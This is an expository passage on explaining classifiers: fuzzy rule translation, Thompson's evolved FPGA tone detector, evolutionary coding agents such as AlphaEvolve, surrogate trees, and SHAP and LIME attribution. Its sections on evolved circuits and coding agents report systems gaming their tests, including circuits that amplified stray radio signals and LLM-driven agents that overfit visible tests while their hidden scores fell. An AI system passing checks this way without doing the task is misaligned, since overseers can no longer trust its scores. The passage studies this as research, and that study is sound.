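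Nobody would show an operator 59,049 rules, and learning algorithms can select a handful. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues asked how simple such a short list is. They translated single-winner fuzzy classifiers into crisp rules, which either apply or do not, without changing any classification. Their algorithm finds each region of the input space where a particular set of fuzzy rules is active, then writes a crisp rule for each possible outcome of the competition among those rules.

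In a small worked example, three fuzzy rules become six crisp ones. The fuzzy rules assign class 0 if the first variable is low, class 1 if the second is high, and class 2 if the first is high. They leave open what happens when the first variable is somewhat low and the second somewhat high, a gap that is easy to miss. The crisp rules fill it by assigning class 0 if the first variable is *more low* than the second is high. For the hospital monitor, a rule of this type might depend on whether a temperature is more low than a pulse is high. A nurse has no way to judge that, because the answer depends on the slopes of the two curves that define "low" and "high".

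In the worst case, *N* fuzzy rules turn into *N* × 2^(*N*−1) crisp ones, which is 5,120 for ten rules. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues tried four settings on each of five standard data sets. The table gives one setting for each, with a decision tree for comparison:

| Data set | Fuzzy rules | Equivalent crisp rules | Accuracy | Rules in decision tree | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
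| Iris flowers | 4 | 4 | 96% | 6 | 94% |
| Credit approval | 3 | 4 | 86% | 58 | 82% |
| Telescope signals | 6 | 143 | 81% | 1,336 | 81% |
| Appendicitis | 10 | 571 | 91% | 13 | 86% |
| Vehicle shapes | 8 | 686 | 44% | 94 | 68% |

The number of fuzzy rules is a poor guide to how complicated a classifier is. Ten fuzzy rules for appendicitis became 571 crisp rules, although the data set covers only 106 patients. On the credit data, by contrast, three fuzzy rules were about as simple as they looked and did slightly better than a tree with 58 rules. The comparison with trees slightly favors the fuzzy classifiers, since many of their crisp equivalents contain comparisons like "more low than high", while a tree's rules use plain cut-offs. With rules restricted to separate rectangular regions, the appendicitis classifier needed 8,192.

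These figures matter more to someone checking the whole classifier than to an operator with one patient. The operator needs only the crisp rule for the region her patient falls in. The translation could supply that rule, which would accurately account for the verdict.

### When "low" no longer means low

In the early decades of fuzzy systems, experts mostly wrote the rules and drew the curves, and researchers took readability for granted. Alonso and colleagues say this changed in the 1990s, when designers began to learn the rules and curves from data. A learning algorithm adjusts a curve to reduce errors, but it has no information about what the word attached to the curve means to people.

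Suppose the monitor's records contain many patients at about 38.2 °C who recovered without trouble. An algorithm could make the classifier more accurate by moving the "low" curve up until it peaks there. The printed rule would still be "if the temperature is low, no alarm", which would mislead a nurse into thinking it was about patients at 36 °C. MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out its reason, but at least its words had their usual meaning.

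Some systems give every rule its own curves instead of using a shared vocabulary. Casillas and colleagues point out that these curves cannot be interpreted as words, since "low" would mean different things in different rules.

Tuning can destroy what Alonso and colleagues call cointension, which means that a word as the reader understands it and the curve the system uses for it pick out roughly the same things. They list conditions that help protect it. A curve should reach 1 somewhere, so that at least one value is a clear example of the word, and it should not dip and rise again. "Low" should come before "medium" and "medium" before "high". Neighbouring curves should be distinct, but they should also overlap enough that every value has a good description. These two conditions conflict, and designers often settle this by having neighbours cross at 0.5. They also give each variable at most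 nine terms, and usually three to five.

A tuned system can meet nearly all of these conditions and still mislead. If "low" peaks at 38.2 °C, "medium" at 39 and "high" at 40, the curves are in order, distinct and well shaped, but all three words are wrong. Ruling this out requires a reference point from outside the data, which one of the conditions provides by requiring certain terms to peak at values with a special meaning, such as normal body temperature. Another safeguard is to compare each tuned curve with the one people had accepted beforehand. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, call this a relative measure and developed one that tracks how far a curve has moved, how its shape has changed and how much of its area still matches the original.

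### Training for accuracy and readability together

*Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, February 2026) builds one of these conditions into training. It introduces X-ANFIS, a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system whose rules each end in a single number. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the numbers that best fit the data and adjusts the curves to reduce the error. It then moves the centres of neighbouring curves to bring their separation closer to a chosen target of 0.5. Separation is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the curves' centres and widths, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

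Khaled and colleagues tested X-ANFIS on nine data sets where the task was to predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, rather than a class. With five rules per system, ordinary training for accuracy left an average separation of 0.08 to 0.16, while X-ANFIS reached 0.50 every time. Accuracy usually suffered little. The share of variation in the outcome that the system accounted for fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on power-plant data and rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on daily bicycle hire. The largest drop was on aerofoil noise, from 0.56 to 0.43. The more obvious method, which adds accuracy and separation into one weighted score, did much worse. Of 500 weightings tried on the power-plant data, those that got even halfway to the target separation produced systems that accounted for less than 0.8 of the variation.

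This is good evidence that accuracy and separation conflict less than people had assumed, but weaker evidence about readability, because the measure counts differences in width as well as position. Five centres between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average, so a separation of 0.5 must come largely from differences in width. A narrow curve in the middle of a wide one can score well, though nobody would naturally call the pair "low" and "medium". The measure also does not test whether a curve is close to the ordinary meaning of its word. Khaled and colleagues found that with 50 rules they could not keep the curves separate without leaving gaps or losing the curves' meaning.

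### Measuring readability, and asking people

Like most of this research, X-ANFIS measures readability with a formula instead of a human reader. Gacto and colleagues sort such formulas by whether they measure complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the curves. Researchers mostly measure complexity, by counting rules, conditions, curves or variables. Measures of meaning include the separation of curves, the number of rules that apply at once, and whether similar conditions lead to similar conclusions. None of these was widely accepted by 2011.

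In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used measures of how readable fuzzy systems are. People's answers about readability varied hugely, but on closer comparison the researchers found some types of user with similar preferences. They concluded that no single number would satisfy everyone and that a measure should adapt to the problem and the user. *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* later used the poll's results to build a framework for such a measure.

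The disagreement fits the relational view of opacity, and it casts doubt on any claim that a classifier is readable just because it has few rules. But a poll records only opinions, so it can't show whether the people who found a system clear could have predicted its next output, or would have done so better than those who found it confusing.

The readability of verbal terms is also open to debate, especially if there are many terms or the users do not know them well. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues make this point, citing *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, a critique by two specialists in fuzzy systems, Mendel and Bonissone (2021). A cardiologist and a new nurse may both read "pulse pressure is low" without difficulty but have different values in mind.

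### The case for fuzzy rules

Hagras, in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, makes the most confident case for using fuzzy rules to explain classifiers. A sharp cut-off of $100,000 makes an income of $99,999 low and one of $100,001 high, a distinction no loan officer would accept. In a fuzzy system, $150,000 can be low to degree 0.3 and high to degree 0.7, much as three people in ten might call it low. Bank staff can read a rule such as "if income is high, the applicant owns a home and has been at the address a long time, then good customer", and they can add rules from experience for situations missing from the data. Hagras also argues that an explanation should include the rules both for and against a decision, because people weigh both. This suits the additive monitor well, since an operator who sees "0.42 for an alarm, 0.58 against" can tell that the case was close.

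The argument about cut-offs is less convincing for the verdict itself, because a classifier must still switch classes at some point. If the patient's pulse stays at 108, the single-winner monitor switches to an alarm at 38.5 °C and the additive one at about 38.9 °C. Neither temperature appears in any rule, whereas a crisp rule would contain its threshold. Crisp rules can also be short and accurate. RIPPER, a standard method for learning them, produced between 2 and 27 rules on the five data sets that Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues used, and it matched or beat the best fuzzy classifier's accuracy on three of those data sets.

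Hagras accepts that long rules and huge rule bases turn fuzzy systems into black boxes. He describes systems for financial data that use only three to six conditions per rule, even with thousands of inputs, and reports that they are far more accurate than decision trees. But a small set of short rules leaves some cases uncovered, and these systems classify those cases by their similarity to existing rules. An applicant may therefore get the outcome of a rule whose conditions she does not meet. To explain the decision truthfully, the bank would have to say that she resembled the customers the rule describes, which is closer to how a kernel machine classifies than to applying a rule.

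Other supporters make more modest claims. Mencar and Alonso, in *Paving the way to explainable Artificial Intelligence with fuzzy modeling*, write that designers cannot assume a fuzzy model will be easy to understand, and that explaining its decisions takes further processing, such as software that turns its reasoning into text. *HILK++* describes a careful design method that uses the same set of terms in all the rules and makes the memberships of every value add up to 1. The method merges rules that differ only in neighbouring terms, so that "high" and "very high" become "high or very high", and drops conditions as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a set limit. Alonso and Magdalena report accuracy comparable to that of neural networks and decision trees on several standard problems. They also note that the final rules depend on the order in which the program tries its simplifications,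 so an operator may get one of several lists that fit the data about equally well.

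## An evolved circuit that was tested first and analysed later

A fuzzy classifier starts from rules in words, even if tuning later distorts them. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a classifier that had no rules. He used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip to tell a low tone from a high one, and he judged each candidate configuration only by its output. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but Thompson had no idea how. By 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained most of it, but not the part that measured time.

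### Breeding a tone detector

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson reports using a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, apply a logic function such as AND, and pass on either the result or one of the incoming signals. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the classifier's parameters were the 1,800 bits that described the whole circuit.

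The circuit was supposed to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. One wave of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, while a cell responds within a few billionths of a second, and many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones.

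The search began with 50 random bit strings. In each generation, a desktop computer loaded the strings onto the chip one at a time and scored the resulting circuits. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm produced the other 49 from parents it picked by rank, so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. With a probability of 0.7, the algorithm cut two parents at the same point and joined the start of one to the end of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

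Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was proportional to

| *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

Although the circuit was evolved, Thompson had to design its test carefully. He chose the constants, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, tiny differences in how the integrator measured the two tones raised the scores of copying circuits, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had also failed.

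At five seconds per test, 50 circuits and 5,000 generations take about two weeks of testing, and the whole run lasted two to three. The best circuit improved as follows:

| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly copies the input |
| 650 | High for 1 kHz, with occasional drops; still copies 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
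| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The two outputs swapped between generations 1,400 and 2,800. This did not affect the score, which ignored the sign of the difference. Along the way, the output took on shapes that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. Logic gates are groups of transistors, and designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off so that people can think in zeros and ones. Thompson's score did not reward following these rules, and the evolved circuits were full of the feedback loops that the rules restrict.

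### Thirty-two cells, some with no path to the output

Thompson could read every bit of the final string, but he learned little from it. He began by tracing every path through wires and cells that led to the output and deleting the rest, which removed about half the circuit. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one at a constant 0 or 1, and kept the change if the score did not fall. Some cells had such small effects that the program did not detect the loss of one, although losing several did visible harm. Thompson checked these by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Thirty-two cells turned out to be necessary.

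Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output, so Thompson's first wiring diagram left them out, even though the circuit needed them. Holding certain ones at a constant value caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another ruined the circuit's performance, even though no neighbour used the result of its function. Thompson suggested that these cells affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

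The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that the chip was exposed to during evolution, centred on 31 °C. At 31 °C its output was steadily high for any tone above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kHz, so it separated the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones with a comfortable margin. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. These changes moved the boundary between high and low. The output for the 10 kHz tone pulsed briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone pulsed briefly to 5 volts when it was cold.

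When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the best string lost about 7 percent of its score. Another string in the population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Based on these tests, a potential operator could trust the circuit on this part of this chip between about 26 and 36 °C, but she had no reason to expect it to work anywhere else.

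### What a five-second test misses

The 7 percent is an average, so the moved circuit could have been slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong now and then. The scores during evolution had the same weakness. The integrator measured each half-second burst in roughly 60,000 steps, so a single spike shorter than about 8 millionths of a second would not have changed the reading.

Rare faults are even harder to catch. If a circuit gave the wrong output for one second in every hour, a five-second test would have about a 1 in 600 chance of overlapping the fault. Even a string that survived unchanged for 1,000 generations would have been tested for less than an hour and a half in total. Thompson could not simply have tested each candidate for an hour, because the same search would then have taken 28 years.

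Slow faults can come from outside the circuit, as its parts warm up or age, or from the circuit itself. A system with feedback loops can behave regularly for a long time and then change abruptly, and a genetic algorithm cannot select against a change that happens after the test ends.

A short test can even favour circuits that only appear to work. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady wave, from ten transistors. The test sampled the output for two thousandths of a second. It also gave credit for any strong signal, because the random early circuits would otherwise have had nothing to improve on. Some of the high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial, and amplifying them. Those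 signals happened to stay steady for the length of the test. The oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) exploited a different weakness, passing the test with a multiple of the target frequency.

### Working out how the circuit kept time

Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether anyone could safely use such a strange circuit. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, had already complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. Routing an internal signal to the outside also sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. Thompson and Layzell therefore combined several indirect methods.

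They first assumed that the cells were acting as ordinary logic gates and drew the logic diagram. The first two of its three parts contained feedback loops, and the third was a loop that held the output steady. According to the diagram, when the input goes high, some gates receive a value that settles their output whatever their other inputs are, as a 0 does for an AND gate. This breaks every loop in the first two parts, and within 20 billionths of a second all their gates reach fixed values, where they stay until the input falls.

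Next they varied the input. The output changed only when the input fell, and the circuit could classify a single pulse. A high pulse lasts 500 millionths of a second in the slow tone and 50 millionths in the fast one, and the correct output appeared within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end. The circuit was therefore responding to the pulse's length, although according to the diagram nothing was happening inside the circuit during the pulse.

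They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They monitored at least one signal from every loop and saw no activity. A detector they built on the chip to catch extremely short pulses found none.

A simulation then failed to reproduce the behaviour, even with adjusted delays and stray capacitances, and so did a copy built from separate chips. These failures suggested that the timing depended on some physical property of the FPGA that the logic diagram left out. The circuit's ancestry also suggested this. The first ancestor to respond to frequency at all had exactly the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The two differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it never used.

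Thompson and Layzell could eventually explain most of the sequence. The length of the pulse leaves some small difference in the first part of the circuit. When the input falls, this difference changes how that part oscillates during the next 100 billionths of a second, and the other two parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells sit beside the paths of these signals and fine-tune their delays. Thompson and Layzell did not find out what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating pulses and self-heating, among other things, and guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging. In Creel's terms, the remaining opacity concerned a particular run on particular hardware, so studying the 1,800 bits could not have removed it.

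Thompson and Layzell could still judge whether the circuit would keep working, and they concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. A circuit with feedback might carry a disturbance from one wave to the next until it eventually failed. This one returned to the same fixed logic state in the high half of every wave, so a disturbance in its logic could not build up. The reset also makes the five-second test more convincing, because each of the 2,500 waves of the slow tone and 25,000 of the fast one was close to a fresh trial.

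This conclusion covers the circuit's own dynamics but not heat, ageing or a change of chip. It also leaves open whether the unidentified effect could drift over the years, because that effect is not part of the logic that is reset. But it is far more than testing alone could have established, and it did not require a complete explanation.

This circuit shows that a classifier can pass its tests by means its maker cannot identify, and that partial analysis can still answer a practical question. We cannot infer from one circuit how often such analysis will succeed. Thompson and Layzell had only 32 cells to study, and they were lucky that the circuit reset itself, since the scoring did not require it.

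### Other evolved circuits

Similar experiments suggest that at least the circuit's sensitivity was typical. Besides the accidental radios, Bird and Layzell obtained ten genuine oscillators from 20 runs, all within 1 percent of the target frequency. They had trouble explaining these too, and a simulation of the circuit did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

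Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a very different frequency on the third. They also loaded a simple oscillator of their own design onto four chips, and it ran on all of them at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Differences between chips of the same model therefore affect even a circuit designed by a person, but they affected the evolved one much more.

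There are few such cases because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip soon after his experiment, and manufacturers kept the format of the configuration bits secret for later FPGAs. Engineers have since worked out the format for one modern family. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's experiment that evolved a new tone discriminator on one of these chips.

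Sekanina (2005) claims that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification, but that people generally do not understand how or why it computes what it does. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group that evolved a satellite antenna, told Salon for *When machines breed* (2004) that some engineers are content with any black box that does the job, while others want to understand what is inside. Lohn said his group could not really help the second group because it often did not know either.

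### When the candidates are programs

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain more because of the physical chip than because of the genetic algorithm that configured it. Some of the chip's unconnected cells affected the circuit's output. This cannot happen in genetic programming, where the candidates are programs or formulas, because code with no path to the output cannot affect the answer.

Evolved programs can still be hard to read because they fill up with surplus code. One theory, which *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces to Andrew Singleton, is that a program with a lot of useless code is less likely to lose something it needs when the algorithm swaps parts of programs at random. Another theory is that the same formula can be written in many more long ways than short ones, so a search among equally good programs drifts towards long ones. Thompson suspected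 that something like the first theory applied to his own circuit. Designs that most mutations don't harm tend to survive, which may be why so few of the 100 cells mattered.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, developed a way to remove the surplus. Their program records the output of every part of a formula on every training case. When two parts always give the same output, it replaces the larger with the smaller, so *x* + *x* + *x* might become 3 × *x*. On five prediction problems, this made the formulas two to three times shorter. Accepting near matches made them 10 to 20 times shorter, but the best formulas became less accurate. In one example, the rougher versions shrank to a single variable or constant and were of little use.

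Banzhaf and Bakurov argue that the shorter formulas are much easier to interpret, but they measured length and did not test this on readers. Even their exact method guarantees that a shortened formula agrees with the original only on the training cases, so it may delete a part that matters only for inputs missing from the training data.

Recent systems replace random mutations with edits by a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one, AlphaEvolve, which gives the better programs in its population to a language model that writes new versions for the next round of scoring. The results can be much easier to read than Thompson's bits. Google DeepMind (2025), which built AlphaEvolve, reports that the system found a simple rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average,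 and engineers can read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also improved an arithmetic circuit by rewriting a description of its logic in Verilog, a language for hardware design. The new version had to pass verification, a check that was impossible for Thompson's circuit because its timing depended on something outside its logic.

Readable code does not necessarily show why a program scores well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems. On mathematical problems, the best program typically grew by a third during a run, while the number of numerical constants in it grew by 70 percent. Much of the program's performance depended on these constants. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the constants, using a standard method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the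 tuned program did at least as well as the run's final result. A person might follow every line of such a program and still not know why a constant is 0.37 rather than 0.52, much as they might not know why a weight in a neural network has the value it does.

The history of a run doesn't help much in explaining its result either. About 30 percent of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the requests that had led to 36 breakthroughs, they almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. The program a run produces is therefore one of many that might have done nearly as well.

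The design of the test matters as much as it did for Thompson. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to pose problems and rewards so that it would find valid solutions. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden test cases to rescore programs written for a set of competitive programming problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems they were scored on, meaning that their programs had become better suited to the visible tests than to the task. On one problem, a system's visible score rose during the run while its hidden score fell by 1,610 rating points. The programs' code was readable, but the researchers found the overfitting by running a second set of tests.

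## Explaining a classifier from its inputs and outputs

Thompson and Layzell needed several years to explain most of a circuit with 32 working cells, and few classifiers will get that much attention. Most post-hoc explanations are produced more quickly, by running the classifier on many inputs and summarising its outputs in a form people can read. Some methods also use the slope of the score, which software can calculate from the parameters, but none of these methods requires anyone to work out what a parameter means.

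### Copying a network into a small tree

Several groups tried to extract rules from neural networks in the early 1990s, but most of their methods only worked for certain network designs or training procedures. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes a more general program, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree to imitate a network and needs only the network's outputs.

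TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's own. It then chooses a question for each branching point. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data lower down the tree, because every question divides the cases into smaller groups. TREPAN makes up new cases that fit the branch and runs the network on them, so that it always has at least 1,000. Its questions can take the form "are at least two of these three signs present?" To decide which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 10 percent of cases reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05 and comes before one that 40 percent reach with disagreement on a tenth, which scores 0.04. In the tests, the program limited each tree to 15 questions.

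Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
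| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees beat the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters could have been due to chance. The extracted trees were also compact. On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree had 10 questions containing 36 conditions, while the C4.5 tree had 155 questions with one condition each.

The trees were less successful as explanations of the networks. A fidelity of 85.7 percent means that the promoter tree disagreed with its network in about one case in seven. Because there are only two classes, either the tree or the network was right each time they disagreed, and the accuracy figures imply that the tree was right in about 40 percent of these cases. Those correct answers make the tree more accurate as a classifier, but they don't help an operator who wants to know why the network gave a wrong answer. She can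 at least run both models on her case, and if their answers differ, she will know that the tree doesn't explain the network's answer.

A surrogate model can give the same answers as a classifier but compute them differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American courts, where judges use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If it uses age in a nonlinear way, a linear model will fit age badly and can partly compensate by using race, which is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A surrogate could therefore use a variable that COMPAS ignores and still have high fidelity,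 which measures only how often the two models' answers match.

### Scoring the inputs behind one output

A doctor usually wants an explanation for one patient, so a surrogate model only has to be accurate for cases like that patient's. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, builds a new surrogate for each case. It makes perhaps a thousand altered copies of the patient's record, runs the classifier on all of them, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a weighted sum of the variables to the classifier's scores, and the coefficients are the feature attributions.

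Shapley attribution adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It needs a baseline, such as a patient with no signs of disease. Starting from the baseline, one switches the variables to the real patient's values one at a time and credits each variable with the change in the score. The credit depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over every possible order. For variable *j* out of *n*, this gives

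φⱼ = Σ over sets *S* without *j* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the score when the variables in *S* have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before *j*.

Suppose one classifier reports a disease (score 1) only if signs A and B are both present, and another reports it if either sign is present. The patient has both signs, and the baseline is a patient with neither. There are two possible orders:

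| Order | "Both" classifier: credit to A, B | "Either" classifier: credit to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B, then A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two classifiers have identical attributions but follow different rules. If the doctor learns that the test for sign A was faulty and the sign is absent, the "both" classifier will no longer give the diagnosis once the entry is corrected, but the "either" classifier still will. She could not have predicted this from the attributions, though she could have found out by changing that one entry and rerunning the classifier.

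LIME can give different results for the two classifiers, depending on its settings. If it uses all four combinations of signs and weights them equally, a plain weighted sum again gives every sign 0.5. If each missing sign halves a copy's weight, each sign gets 0.67 for the "both" classifier and 0.33 for the "either" classifier. With still more weight on the closest copies, these numbers approach 1 and 0 respectively, which are the actual effects of removing one sign. The person who runs LIME chooses the weights, and a doctor who sees only the result would not know what they were.

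Shapley attribution also requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. Ten variables have 1,024 possible sets, and 30 have more than a billion. The usual software, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the average from a sample of sets. It also usually takes its baseline values from a selection of real cases, so a patient's attributions depend on which other patients are selected.

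### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with the two signs is far more general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole score. Shapley attribution has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the score along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

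A loan model with one variable shows how such methods fail. Suppose the baseline is an income of $20,000, which scores 0.4, and the applicant earns $50,000 and scores 0.6. Any complete method must attribute +0.2 to income. But the score could rise steadily with income, or it could climb to 0.8 at $40,000 and then fall steadily, passing 0.6 at $50,000. A raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, yet the attribution is +0.2 in both.

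According to the theorem, no rule for reading such attributions can beat guessing on every model. If a rule detects a falling score at least 90 percent of the time on every model where the score falls, it also raises a false alarm at least 90 percent of the time on some model where the score rises. The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, which it nearly always does. It also requires the possible models to be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Most attribution methods work correctly on linear models, which do not meet it.

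A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the failure happens in networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a variable would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the variable at all. They checked these predictions by varying the input by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which give the slope of the score at the case itself, did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

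The remedy they suggest is to run the classifier many times with the relevant input changed. If the score can change no faster than the input, *n* random trials will detect a sensitive variable with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

where δ is the size of the change in the input and ε is the smallest change in the score that matters. For a 5 percent change in the input and a 1 percent change in the score, five trials give a 92 percent chance of detection. Testing ten variables together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 trials for a similar chance. That is still cheap for many classifiers, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of variables. The user also has to decide beforehand what she wants to know, whereas SHAP produces a list of numbers whether she has a question or not.

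### Saliency maps and conflicting methods

Software often displays an image classifier's attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the most important pixels. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper pictures, barely changed. Much of what people had taken for an explanation was the object's outline, which an edge detector can find without any network.

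A map that passes this test can still leave out how the network uses the pixels. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Viewers usually don't see this problem because people who demonstrate a method usually show only the map for the correct class.

Later tests found some use for saliency maps. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained networks on pictures of shapes and dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. For convolutional networks, a standard design for images, about 95 percent of the attribution fell on the object when the training backgrounds gave no clue to the class, and about half when they did. A developer could therefore use the maps as a warning that a network was relying on the background, though they did not show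 what it was using there.

Different explanation methods also often conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) applied several popular methods to the same outputs and interviewed data scientists who used them. The methods frequently picked different variables as the most important or disagreed about whether a variable counted for or against the outcome. The data scientists had no principled way to decide which method to believe.

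Some of this conflict is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, while Shapley attribution gives an average over many large ones. For the "either" classifier, it is correct both that removing one sign has no effect and that the sign's Shapley value is 0.5. But an operator who gets two sets of numbers labelled "importance" has no way to know that they measure different things.

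### Testing the methods on known answers

Researchers can check attributions directly if they build a classifier whose workings they know. Lee and colleagues did this with small networks they designed by hand, each performing one simple operation. The common methods did well when the network computed a weighted sum, but all did worse when one variable could cancel another. Most also did worse on "and" and "or", though Integrated Gradients made no errors on either. On "and", KernelSHAP had an error of 0.36, while a slower sampling method that also estimates Shapley values had an error of 0.01. The tests also uncovered a discrepancy in Captum, a widely used software library. Its version of the DeepLIFT method applied a correction at the wrong step and gave large attributions to variables that had no effect on the output, an error nobody could have noticed from the attributions alone.

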